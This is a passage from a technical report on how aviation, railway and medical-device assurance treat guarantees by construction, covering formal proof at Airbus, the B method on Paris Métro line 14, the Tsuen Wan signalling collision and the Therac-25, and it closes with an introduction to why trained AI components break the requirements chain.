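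Before DO-333 existed, Airbus earned credit for unit proof, which replaced unit tests for parts of its critical software. According to Moy, Airbus used the Caveat tool to prove low-level requirements on the A380 in 2002. Because DO-178B did not provide for this, Airbus had to agree on an alternative method with the authorities. Engineers wrote a contract for each C function during detailed design, programmed the function and gave both to Caveat. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus expert, report that this took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool could repeat the proofs automatically after a change.

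By 2018 Airbus was replacing Caveat with Frama-C and linking it to other tools. One of them, Astrée, proves the absence of run-time errors and checks assumptions that Frama-C relies on, such as that no calculation overflows. Brahmi and colleagues illustrate the process with a function that reports on a transfer of data within the computer. Its contract requires it to read a status register exactly once and then return one of three results:

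- "busy" if the busy bit is set
- "error" if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set
- "OK" if both are clear

The tools proved the function correct without human help. They also check that the cases in a contract cover every possible state. If the designer had misread the hardware manual and confused the two bits, the proof would still have succeeded.

On two medium-sized projects, engineers could use unit proof for about 90% of the implementation, and about 90% of those proofs were automatic once the engineers had described what stays true during each loop. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues acknowledge that it had not reached this target and expect a saving of 50%, though they have no definite measurements. Reviewers still had to check some preconditions by hand, which leaves a gap like the one that hid the bug in openHiTLS.

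Dassault's results are more modest. The company experimented with the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The software is C code generated from diagrams, and its units average about 50,000 lines. Dassault's engineers wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could violate a few hundred conditions, most of them limits on the range of a value. They proved about 85% of the conditions with an analysis tool that tracks the possible range of each variable, and the rest with a second tool.

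Setting up the analysis took about one person-month, roughly as long as the manual analysis it replaced. The manual analysis had to be repeated for every release, so the change saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Dassault had relied on human analysis and had never tested these conditions, although Moy and Ledinot present both companies as having replaced testing with proof. Dassault's experiment therefore shows that proof can replace tedious reasoning by experts, but provides little evidence about how well proof replaces tests.

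Few others seem to have followed at first. Moy wrote in 2017, five years after the adoption of DO-333, that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. His employer, AdaCore, sells a proof tool and would have had reason to report a success. Moy blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply the supplement. NASA had foreseen this problem and in 2012 commissioned worked examples for a flight guidance system. Its *DO-333 Case Studies* presents them as an aid to applicants and authorities.

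### The Overarching Properties

Rushby criticises DO-178B for not stating the purpose of most of its objectives, which makes it hard to judge whether a new method serves that purpose equally well. Engineers from the FAA, NASA and industry have since proposed three Overarching Properties that any approved product should have, whatever methods its developers used:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is the behaviour that the aircraft needs.
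- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

A guarantee by construction can do little to establish intent. Writing a requirement formally may expose gaps and contradictions, but a proof that the fuel program opens its valve at 1,000 kg is no evidence that 1,000 kg is the right threshold.

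A guarantee by construction can support correctness to the extent that it covers the defined behaviour. A proof that a valve function meets its complete contract is strong evidence for that function, while unit types rule out only unit errors. In both cases, developers also need evidence about foreseeable operating conditions, for example that tank sensor readings stay within the range the proof assumes.

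Narrow guarantees may be most useful for showing innocuity. Suppose the fuel program contains a leftover maintenance routine that no requirement covers. Partitioning can guarantee that the routine never overwrites the flight controls' memory, and a data-flow proof can guarantee that it never affects the valve commands. Neither guarantee requires anyone to specify what the routine should do. But if the routine could crash the fuel program, engineers would still need the safety analysis of the whole aircraft to decide whether losing that program in flight is safe.

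## How railway assurance treats guarantees

Railways used guarantees by construction long before they used software. An interlocking lets a train take a route through a junction only when no other train can get in its way, a task that has hardly changed since the nineteenth century. In the mechanical interlockings of that time, one lever physically blocked another. Relay circuits began to take over the task in 1929 and computers in 1978, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026).

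### Two routes and one shared section

Suppose two lines merge just before a platform. Route 1 leads from signal 1 through a stretch of track, section X, to the platform. Route 2 leads from signal 2 through the same section. Before either signal turns green, the interlocking has to reserve X for that signal's route, move the points (the movable rails) into position and lock them. It releases X after the train has passed.

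Engineers state the safety rule as an invariant, a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. An obvious candidate is that the two signals are never green together:

not (signal 1 is green and signal 2 is green).

This invariant is too weak. Signal 1 turns red as soon as a train passes it, while the train is still in X. If signal 2 then turns green, the invariant still holds, but a second train can run into the first. A better invariant counts trains instead of signals:

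(trains in X) + (trains with permission to enter X) ≤ 1.

Early researchers made a similar choice. In the 1990s, they mostly verified rules about signals and points, such as the rule that opposing signals are never green at once. They only later verified that trains cannot collide or derail.

Model checking suits this problem well. A model checker takes a description of a system with finitely many states and determines whether a property holds in all of them. If it doesn't, the tool prints a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. For the weak design, the sequence would be: signal 1 turns green, train 1 passes it, signal 1 turns red, signal 2 turns green, train 2 enters X. The tool finds this sequence because it tries every order of events, including those a tester might never try.

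An interlocking has few continuous quantities to complicate the model. A signal is red or green, and a section is empty or occupied. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which for a station with 200 such yes-or-no variables is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a study in which two well-known model checkers could handle only small networks.

Later tools get around this in two ways. They ignore most variables when they check a particular rule, because a signal at one end of a station rarely depends on points at the other. They also use induction. If the invariant holds at the start, and every possible step from a state where it holds leads to another where it holds, then it always holds, and the tool does not have to visit the states one by one.

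Such tools are now used routinely. RATP, the Paris transport operator, tried one alongside conventional testing on metro line 3bis in 2009 and then adopted it for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Model checking is analysis rather than construction, so engineers have to repeat it when the track layout or the logic changes.

### The B method

The B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, produces a guarantee by construction. Developers who use it write the specification, the intermediate designs and the program in one mathematical notation.

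The developers begin with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations. Here the only variable is the set of routes that currently hold X. The invariant is that this set has at most one member. The operation "reserve" adds a route to the set and has the precondition that the set is empty. The operation "release" removes a route.

A tool generates proof obligations from this text, which are statements that must be true for every operation to preserve the invariant. For "reserve", the obligation is that adding one route to an empty set leaves at most one member, which is true. If the developers had forgotten the precondition, the obligation would have been that adding a route to any set with at most one member leaves at most one. That is false when route 1 already holds X and the new route is 2, so the proof would fail and expose the mistake.

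The next step is refinement. Computers handle numbers more easily than sets, so the developers replace the set with a number h, which is 0 if no route holds X and otherwise the number of the route that does. They state this link between the set and h as another invariant. New proof obligations require every step of the numerical version to match a step that the abstract machine permits. A large program may go through several refinements, and tools can now propose many of them automatically.

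The last refinement uses only B0, a part of the notation that leaves no choices open and corresponds directly to ordinary programming constructs. A translator turns it into code in a language such as Ada. If the prover and the translator are sound, the resulting program does what the abstract machine specifies. However, the proof does not show that the computer's record of a train's position is correct.

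### Paris Métro line 14

The best-known use of the B method is the driverless line 14 in Paris, which opened in October 1998. Software written in B locates the trains, supervises their speed, applies the brakes and communicates with the interlocking and the platform doors. It comprises more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved all but 8.1% of these automatically, and people had to help with the remaining 2,250 or so. The shuttle at Roissy airport later needed 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but only 3.3% of those required manual work.

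The developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical components on either project, but they kept integration and whole-system tests. Ter Beek and colleagues conclude that formal proof could be a sufficient basis for safety assurance "in place of traditional test campaigns". One of them works for CLEARSY, which makes Atelier B, the main industrial tool for the method.

Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* describes how the operator, RATP, ran its own checks in addition to the manufacturer's, rather than relying on proof alone. RATP's engineers built 23 models of safety functions and ran 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator. They made 400 safety remarks about the software specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

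Boulanger belonged to the laboratory that carried out this validation, so he too had a reason to emphasise its value. He also gives no breakdown of the 110 anomalies. Some may have been in unproved parts, or been found before the proofs were complete. The 400 remarks are easier to interpret, because they concern the specification, which a proof takes as given. On line 14, proof replaced the tests that compare a component with its specification, and a large test campaign still covered everything else.

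Boulanger reports nothing about errors found later except that the line has run "without problem" since 1998. Even if this means that the software never failed dangerously, the record is too short to demonstrate the highest railway integrity level, SIL 4, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Nineteen trains running 18 hours a day for 15 years accumulate about 1.9 million train-hours. By the rule that t ≈ 3/λ, that many hours without a dangerous failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The proofs and other evidence about the design have to support the claim that the rate is a further 160 times lower.

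### What the standards ask for

Two European standards govern most of this evidence. EN 50128 covers software, and EN 50129 covers the safety case, the railway term for an assurance case, for the complete electronic system. EN 50128 grades techniques by integrity level, from R (recommended) through HR (highly recommended) to M (mandatory). A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. The final draft of the 2011 edition, which Boulanger reproduces, grades techniques for design and implementation as follows:

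| Technique | SIL 0 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed language | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods | – | R | HR |
| Modelling | R | HR | HR |
| Modular approach | HR | M | M |
| Design and coding standards | HR | HR | M |

The draft also lists approved combinations. For SIL 3 and 4, the combination includes a modular approach, well-defined components, coding standards, a strongly typed language and either formal methods or modelling. A team can therefore reach SIL 4 by modelling its design, without proving anything. At SIL 1 and 2, a strongly typed language is one of three options, alongside structured programming and a suitable programming language.

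Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods mandatory at the highest level in one passage and strongly recommended in another. The second description fits the table. EN 50716, published in 2023 as the successor to EN 50128, also covers software on board trains. According to the same survey, it confirms the recommendations about formal methods and puts more emphasis on modelling. EN 50128 will remain until all of Europe has adopted EN 50716.

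These grades apply to techniques, not results, so they are open to Jackson's objection that using a good technique is not evidence of a good product. They also do not specify how much testing a proof may replace. The 2011 draft requires developers to measure test coverage at every level, and it accepts methods such as static analysis for code that is impractical to test. Boulanger lists the resulting questions among the standard's practical difficulties: whether "properties coverage" replaces test coverage if proof replaces tests, and how a team can guarantee that its properties cover the whole model. In aviation, DO-333 addresses these questions with four explicit conditions.

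EN 50129 requires a safety case that covers more than the software. It must show that the system works correctly, what happens when its parts fail, how it copes with outside influences, and under what conditions operators may use it. It must also include evidence that the organisation managed quality and safety properly. A complete set of B proofs would mainly help to show that the system works correctly.

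### The track, the trains and the computer

The zone controller in Alstom's URBALIS 400 system is a trackside computer that keeps trains apart. Its developers had used the B method to prove that the software met its specification, but this proof could not show that the algorithm kept trains apart. Engineers therefore built a second model in Event-B, a version of B for whole systems. The model includes each train's actual position and the protective zone that the software calculates around it, so the engineers could prove statements about how the two relate.

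Similar work for New York's Flushing line covered the interfaces between subsystems. CLEARSY's engineers proved that trains could not collide, exceed their speed limits or cross unlocked points, as long as each subsystem behaved as the others required. The main practical benefit was a list of these requirements, which the engineers could give to the people responsible for each subsystem. Other evidence was needed to establish whether the subsystems met them.

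Site data is another weak point. Suppliers usually write one generic program and adapt it to each line with tables of track sections, gradients, speed limits and routes. If a table omits that routes 1 and 2 share section X, a proved program may let two trains into X at once. EN 50128 therefore has separate requirements for preparing such data. On line 14, RATP generated the data a second time with its own tool and compared the two versions. It also checked that the data followed certain rules, such as that all track sections link up correctly and each route agrees with the position of its points.

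Engineers now often write these rules in B and let a tool check the tables. Siemens first tried this with ProB, a model checker, on data with three deliberate errors, and the tool found four errors. In later use it found at least one real defect that manual review had missed. Some suppliers run a second, independent tool in case the first has a fault. But if a surveyor recorded the wrong position for a signal and the tables repeat it consistently, both tools may accept the tables.

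A proof also assumes that the computer executes the program correctly. Line 14 protects this assumption with a coded processor, a technique that stores numbers in a redundant form so that hardware errors become visible. In a simplified version, the computer stores a value x as

c = A·x + B,

where A is a fixed number and B is a signature that belongs to that variable. To check the value, it subtracts B and tests whether A divides the rest. With A = 97 and B = 12, the value 5 becomes 497. If a disturbance flips the last bit, 497 becomes 496, and 496 − 12 = 484 is not a multiple of 97.

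The code also detects errors in the sequence of operations. Adding a variable with signature 12 to another with signature 30 must give a result with signature 42. If the processor fetches a variable with signature 7 instead of the second one, the result has signature 19 and the check fails. A further term that changes with every cycle reveals values left over from an earlier cycle. About one in A random errors goes undetected, so real systems use a much larger A. When a check fails, the equipment withdraws permission to move and the trains brake.

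The coded processor and the proof catch different errors. If a programmer adds where the specification says subtract, the proof fails, but the processor's check succeeds because the expected signature comes from the same wrong program. If a memory chip is defective, the check fails even though the proof still holds.

Degraded operation, in which part of the system has failed or is missing, is harder to cover with a proof. Line 14 could run trains manually, and its designers also had to allow for trains without the automatic equipment. In New York, Siemens included the fallback modes of the Canarsie line's train control in the software it developed in B, so developers can extend a proof to failures they foresee. But controllers sometimes authorise a driver to pass a red signal because the equipment has failed. The invariant for section X constrains only the signals, which the driver may then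 ignore, so safety depends on what the controllers know about the track ahead.

### The collision on the Tsuen Wan line

Two trains without passengers collided in Hong Kong while a signalling system was changing over to such a fallback mode. The operator, MTR, was using 34 trains to rehearse a computer failure on the new signalling system for its Tsuen Wan line. At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, on a crossover (a link between two tracks) outside Central station, a train entering the station at 19 km/h struck one leaving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

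Hong Kong's safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), investigated. Its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) describes three computers, A, B and C, one of which controls the trains at any time. B keeps an exact copy of A's data and takes over if A fails. C takes over if both fail. C was supposed to receive only part of the data and rebuild the rest from its own database and the trackside equipment, so that corrupted data could not disable all three computers. The data it had to rebuild included the "conflict zones", places such as the crossover where the system may admit only one train at a time.

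The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, discovered in June 2017 that its program was copying everything to C, and changed the program in July. MTR's investigation panel, whose findings appear in the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), identified three errors in this change:

1. The developers did not record in their design documents that the program no longer copied the conflict zones, so nobody planned a test or a safety analysis for this.
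2. A programming error prevented C from rebuilding the conflict zones.
3. Nothing stopped C from taking control without them.

On the night of the accident, engineers switched off A and B at about 2:34. C took over, cancelled all routes and stopped the trains, as its designers intended. A controller then restarted the trains one at a time. C set a route over the crossover for the train leaving Central, and at 2:44:01 it set a conflicting route for the arriving train. Both trains moved off automatically. The driver of the arriving train saw the other and pressed the emergency button, but could not stop in time.

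C's list of conflict zones did not include the one at Central. A rule such as "for every conflict zone on the list, admit at most one train" is automatically satisfied when the list is empty, so a computer can obey it without protecting any zone.

The protection had a safety case and safety certificates from the contractor. Neither investigation mentions a formal proof of the software, so the collision is not a case of a failed proof. From October 2018, the contractor's safety documents no longer limited the number of trains in a test or the distance between them. The three computers had identical hardware and software, and a plug set the role of each. The contractor therefore simulated the common software but did not repeat the simulations on C, although the plug made C behave differently in the respect that mattered in the collision.

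An independent assessor hired by MTR had already reported weaknesses in the contractor's safety assurance in October 2018. In February and March 2019 the assessor doubted that the system fully met international standards. Many potential safety anomalies had been found in the core software after its certification, and the assessor considered the resulting risk unacceptable. But the assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests, and nobody clearly advised MTR to stop the exercises. Consultants to EMSD found that people had misread a slide presentation as authorisation for the exercises. The consultants also concluded that the contractor's processes did not comply with EN 50128 or EN 50129, both of which the contract required.

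A proof might have caught the programming error, because it would have had to show that whenever C takes control, its list contains every conflict zone in its area. The faulty program did not meet this condition, so the proof would have failed. But the developers would first have had to include the takeover in their model, and they had not even recorded the change in their documents. A simpler safeguard would have been an interlock that prevented a computer without conflict zones from taking control, which would have kept the trains at a standstill.

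It is less certain that more testing would have helped. EMSD thought full simulation of the switch to C might have revealed the fault, but its consultants doubted that a planned independent audit of the software would have. MTR extended the assessor's task to cover tests on the track and agreed to simulate more situations before running trains. According to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026), MTR scheduled the new system to enter service about seven years after the collision, once each train had completed at least 200 kilometres of test runs.

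## How medical device assurance treats guarantees

A medical device manufacturer can use an interlock to lower the integrity level of the software whose failures it guards against, which reduces the verification that software needs. A programming language's guarantee does not have this effect. The difference comes from two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management of the whole device and IEC 62304 for the development and maintenance of its software.

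### The order of preference

When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider three kinds of control, in this order:

1. inherently safe design and manufacture
2. protective measures in the device or in the manufacturing process
3. information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users

The Therac radiotherapy machines, which predate the standard, provide an example of each. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe how Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which could also treat patients with electrons. Because the Therac-6 had only one mode, it could not operate in the wrong one. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam off if the set-up was wrong. AECL then built the Therac-25 on its own. This machine also had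 two modes but relied largely on software to keep them apart. After two overdoses in Texas that both proved fatal, AECL told clinics to stop using the key that moved the cursor back up the screen, and to remove its cap and tape its contacts open.

An interlock counts as a protective measure, but a type-safe interface is harder to classify. Unit types remove only one cause of overdose, as the infusion-rate example showed, whereas a syringe too small to hold a dangerous dose would remove the hazard itself. A manufacturer could still call unit types inherently safe design, because a program with a unit mix-up never reaches a pump.

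ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is in place and effective, and to check whether it creates new risks. An interlock, for example, could block an action that it should allow.

### How an interlock lowers the software class

IEC 62304 divides software into classes A, B and C. Since an amendment in 2015, manufacturers have determined the class in three steps:

1. They assume that the software fails. If the failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, the class is A.
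2. If it can, they consider the risk controls outside the software. If these make the risk acceptable, the class is also A.
3. If the risk is still unacceptable, the class is C where the harm could be death or serious injury, and B where it could only be a less serious injury.

For classification, the probability of a software failure is always taken to be 1. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to classification.

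Suppose a mechanical valve limits a pump's flow and fails to act on one occasion in 10,000. The probability of an overdose is then 1 × 10⁻⁴, and only a better valve can lower it, however well the developers wrote the program.

The original 2006 edition let manufacturers lower the class only for hardware controls, and only by one step at a time. The amendment also accepts an independent software system or a clinical procedure, such as a second nurse checking the dose, and software can move directly from C to A. The class determines much of the remaining work:

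| Work on the software | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, tests of the complete software system, handling of reported problems | yes | yes | yes |
| Architecture, verification of each unit, integration tests | no | yes | yes |
| Detailed design of each unit, extra acceptance criteria | no | no | yes |

The manufacturer must also verify the interlock. If the interlock has its own software, that software needs a safety class too, based on the harm its failure could cause.

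A language guarantee cannot lower the software's safety class because it works inside the software that manufacturers have to assume will fail. But it can make some of the verification easier. The extra acceptance criteria for class C include the initialisation of variables, memory overflows, boundary conditions and the order of events. A compiler that rejects every read of an uninitialised variable deals with initialisation for all the units it checks. It won't check the order of events unless the developers have encoded that order in the types.

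A guarantee might also help a manufacturer give different classes to different parts of one program. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer can show that the parts are segregated. The standard gives separate processors as an example, but it allows other means if the architecture makes them effective. Memory safety is a good reason to believe that a display routine can't overwrite the dose calculation, but the routine could still use so much processor time that the calculation finishes late.

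A second edition of IEC 62304 may replace these classes. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), level I would essentially replace class A, and level II would replace B and C. BSI, the British standards body, says conformity under the draft is determined by inspecting documents and assessing processes and activities, so the evidence would still be mainly about process. The Johner Institute reports that German committee members are discussing ways for manufacturers to keep the distinction between B and C within level II.

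Sources disagree about when the second edition of IEC 62304 will be published. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a vendor's page, lists 22 May 2026 as the start of the final-draft phase and gives late 2026 as the earliest publication date. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 committee draft and was about to issue a second committee draft. The institute does not expect a final draft until 2028, which could delay publication until 2029. Its account is more detailed, and there have been delays before. iTeh Standards' *Health software*, a catalogue entry, records a decision to drop a draft from 2021. The 2006 edition, with its 2015 amendment, remains in force.

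### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from Therac-25 machines. The computers on earlier models only added convenience to hardware that could work alone, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware's interlocks in the Therac-25.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the number. Under IEC 62304, AECL would have had to assume a probability of 1 for software failure when it chose the software's safety class.

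In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected the entry. One task in the program used the corrected entry to position the turntable, which held different equipment for each mode. Another task chose the beam settings from the original entry, then spent about 8 seconds adjusting several magnets. It cleared a flag too early, so it detected changes only while setting the first magnet. The operator finished her correction within the 8 seconds, so the machine combined the turntable position for electrons with the beam settings for X-rays. The program seems to have had no check that the two agreed.

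The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. One software safeguard did shut off the beam, but too late, because it needed three consecutive high readings from the radiation detectors, which took 0.3 seconds. The console then displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed a single key to continue. Three weeks after this overdose, the same fault killed a second patient at the clinic.

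A different fault caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program repeatedly ran a test that added 1 to a counter. If the counter was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position. This software interlock's rule was sound, but the program did not always apply it. The counter occupied one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command while the counter was at zero and the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. Instead of 86 rads, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

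The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the software of the Therac-25 at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever new students started using it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which caused the faulty program to try to start the beam with the wrong set-up. The protective circuits then stopped it. This had happened ever since the university acquired the machine, but nobody traced the trips to the software until after the accidents in Texas. The interlock protected patients but also hid the fault, because staff treated the trips as a nuisance. Under the 2015 rules, the Therac-20's software could have had a lower class than the Therac-25's for this hazard, even though both programs contained the error.

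After Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. An official wrote in an internal memorandum that AECL's proposed changes would probably correct the faults found at Tyler, but that the FDA could not be reasonably confident about the system as a whole. AECL added the interlock, a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant it hired to inspect the code found no path on which the functions for scanning the beam and selecting its energy would go wrong, but the code was too complex for much confidence in that result. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

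The Therac-25 case supports hardware interlocks more strongly than it supports better programming. Leveson and Turner, like Rushby, mostly blame requirements for software-related accidents, and they consider this one unusual because it involved coding errors. They regard safety as a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that some manufacturers still use. Such a backup may no longer be independent enough to justify a lower class.

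### From the door to the beam stop

Two university teams have tried to connect a safety requirement for a radiotherapy machine to its code in a single argument. *A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation* (Near, Milicevic and colleagues, 2011) describes a dependability case, a form of assurance case, built at MIT for the proton therapy centre at Massachusetts General Hospital. The team chose one property, that the system inserts a physical stop into the beam if someone opens the treatment-room door during a session.

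A sensor reports the open door to a control unit, which sends a message to a relay program that notifies the treatment manager. The treatment manager and a second manager then instruct another control unit to insert the stop. The team gave each component a property of the form "if this event happens, that event follows", so that the properties together implied the requirement. They then checked the two managers by showing that a call to the function for an open door always leads to a call to the function that inserts the stop.

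Their tool follows the program's normal path from the first function to the second. At each condition, it tries to determine which branch the program will take. If one branch leads immediately to an error, the tool takes the other and records a side condition, an assumption that somebody still has to justify. If it can't decide, it prompts the user. One of the system's developers supplied 12 facts, including that the system is irradiating a patient when the door opens. With these, the tool took 45 seconds and examined only 1,026 of the roughly 250,000 lines of code.

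It produced 20 side conditions in four groups:

| What has to hold | How a failure could keep the beam on | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program can log the event | Logging fails before the program reaches the beam stop | Log the event afterwards |
| Standard text and file functions work | The program crashes while it composes a log entry, or the disk is full | Use safer text functions |
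| The messaging software works | The command never reaches the beam stop | Build a separate channel for emergencies |
| Shared variables have the right values | Less critical code has changed them | Treat all code that can change them as safety-critical |

Near and colleagues found no evidence of bugs. Their analysis is useful mainly for its side conditions, which show that stopping the beam depended on tasks as unimportant as writing to a log. A memory-safe language would only partly remove some of these conditions. A faulty text function might stop the program in an orderly way instead of corrupting memory, but still before the program inserted the beam stop.

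The analysis does not cover timing, so it cannot show that the beam stops before the person at the door receives a harmful dose. It also cannot handle tasks that run at the same time, so it would probably have missed the fault at Tyler. A separate hardware system can also shut off the beam, so the centre does not rely on the software alone.

### The neutron therapy system

The University of Washington has treated patients with neutrons since 1984. Its control system, described in Jacky's *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, divides its functions among fixed hardware, programmable logic controllers (simple industrial computers), microcomputers with permanent programs, and general-purpose computers, which handle only tasks that depend on a patient's prescription. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, by Ernst, Grossman and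 colleagues, explains that staff can therefore switch off the beam even if the control software crashes. But this software loads each prescription into the machine and could load a lethal one, so the engineers treat it as safety-critical.

Researchers at the university later built a machine-checked case for one property: the beam turns off if any setting of the machine moves outside the prescribed tolerance, unless the operator has overridden the check. They modelled the system in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. The tool found none among sequences of up to ten events, as long as every component had its stated property. An earlier version of the model had produced a counterexample in which the network lost a message, so the team added the assumption that the network never does. They then collected evidence for each layer:

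| Layer | Evidence | Problems that came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Automatic proof for every state and input | A wrong angle comparison and a hidden dependence on a library bug |
| References within that software | A checker for broken links | 59 links to missing records, including three serious ones |
| Logic controller and its connection to the software | Two specialised checkers | A relay in the model that did not exist in the machine |
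| Relays, embedded computers, network and moving parts | Written statements from experts | None reported |

The control software compares the angle of the gantry, the rotating arm that aims the beam, with the prescribed angle. The engineers wanted angles 360 degrees apart to count as equal. The program mistakenly accepted any two angles equally far from 180 degrees, so a gantry at 200 degrees satisfied a prescription for 160. The engineers had noticed an error in a test run and told the researchers only that it involved this angle. The proof tool then found a combination of angles that should have stopped the beam but did not. Types that track units would have accepted the comparison, because both values were in degrees.

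The other defect involved a library function that selects part of a list. According to the documentation, the selection includes the last position, but the installed version of the library left it out. The control program worked only because of this bug. If the engineers had upgraded to a corrected library, the beam might have stayed on with a setting out of tolerance. The researchers found the problem because they had built their proof tool from the documentation.

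The whole case, including the tools, is 2,700 lines of code and takes less than an hour to check, so engineers can recheck it after each change. But the automatic check treats all evidence alike. For the bottom layer, it confirms only that an expert's statement exists, and a human reviewer has to judge whether the statement is enough.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA treats interlocks differently than IEC 62304 does. Its guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. Manufacturers should provide the enhanced level if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. They assess this risk before taking any risk controls into account, so an interlock that moves software from class C to class A does not reduce the documentation the FDA expects. At the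 enhanced level, that documentation includes unit and integration test protocols and results.

For infusion pumps, the FDA also asks for an assurance case. Its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that manufacturers argue, with evidence, that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use and environment. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. In one type of fault, the software counted a single keystroke more than once, so a rate of 10 mL/h could become 100 mL/h. A proof about the flow calculation could support one claim in the assurance case, but other claims would have to cover hazards such as keypad faults, battery failures and user mistakes.

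*General Principles of Software Validation*, an FDA guidance document from 2002, lists static analysis, inspections and testing among the methods of verification, and warns that testing alone is usually not sufficient. It also expects manufacturers to compile the final code with the most rigorous error checking the compiler offers, or to document why they did not. A clean result from a type checker is thus part of the normal record. But the FDA has no counterpart to DO-333, the aviation supplement that specifies when a proof may replace tests, so a manufacturer that wants to drop unit tests has to justify that decision itself.

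### A qualified Rust compiler

Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene Achieves IEC 62304 Qualification* (January 2025) announced that the company's compiler for the Rust programming language had achieved "IEC 62304 Class C qualification". The compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that could use memory after releasing it or let two tasks change the same data without coordination. The compiled program checks array bounds as it runs.

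IEC 62304 assigns classes to the software in a device, not to the tools that build it. The qualification therefore means an assessor considers the compiler suitable for building class C software. The announcement names neither the assessor nor the criteria. A vendor typically qualifies a compiler by specifying how it should behave, testing a particular version on particular processors, and listing its known faults and the conditions for safe use.

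A qualified compiler is thus evidence for two of the premises behind a language guarantee: that the checker rejects the programs it should, and that the translation preserves the meaning of the programs the checker accepts. This evidence rests largely on tests, so it is weaker than CompCert's proof. It also applies only to the qualified versions and platforms, and the release in the announcement was qualified for two processor families with specified operating environments. It is not evidence that any particular medical program meets its requirements, or that those requirements are safe.

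It also does not cover everything in a finished program. Developers can mark sections of Rust as "unsafe", which suspends some of the checks. The Rust compiler also does not check any C code the program uses, and a stray write there can corrupt the Rust code's data. Ferrous Systems nonetheless advertises a tool for connecting Rust to existing C libraries while "maintaining Rust's strong safety and concurrency guarantees".

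Some of the Therac-25's faults could have occurred even in a program written entirely in safe Rust. The compiler would have rejected the uncoordinated sharing of variables between tasks. The programmer could have fixed that by adding locks, but the program could still have missed the operator's correction at Tyler, because locks don't ensure that a task reads a variable at the right time. With Rust's default settings, the counter overflow at Yakima would have stopped a development build with an error, but in a release build the counter would have returned to zero without warning. Even a qualified compiler would have preserved that fault unless the developers had turned on overflow checks for the release.

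## Why AI components break the chain, and what authorities ask of them

Aviation, railway and medical assurance depend on a chain from the needs of the whole system, through written requirements, to the code. A guarantee by construction strengthens one link in that chain. With a trained AI model, people still write down the component's purpose, but a training program determines how the component achieves it, so the lower links are missing.

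### What is missing below the top requirement

Suppose a computer recommends the cruising altitude that burns the least fuel. In a conventional program, an engineer writes the fuel formula and the search for the best altitude. A neural network instead passes its inputs, such as weight and wind, through layers of simple units called neurons. With two inputs, a typical neuron computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

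The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are called parameters, and w₁ and w₂ are also called weights. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs resemble the examples in its data.

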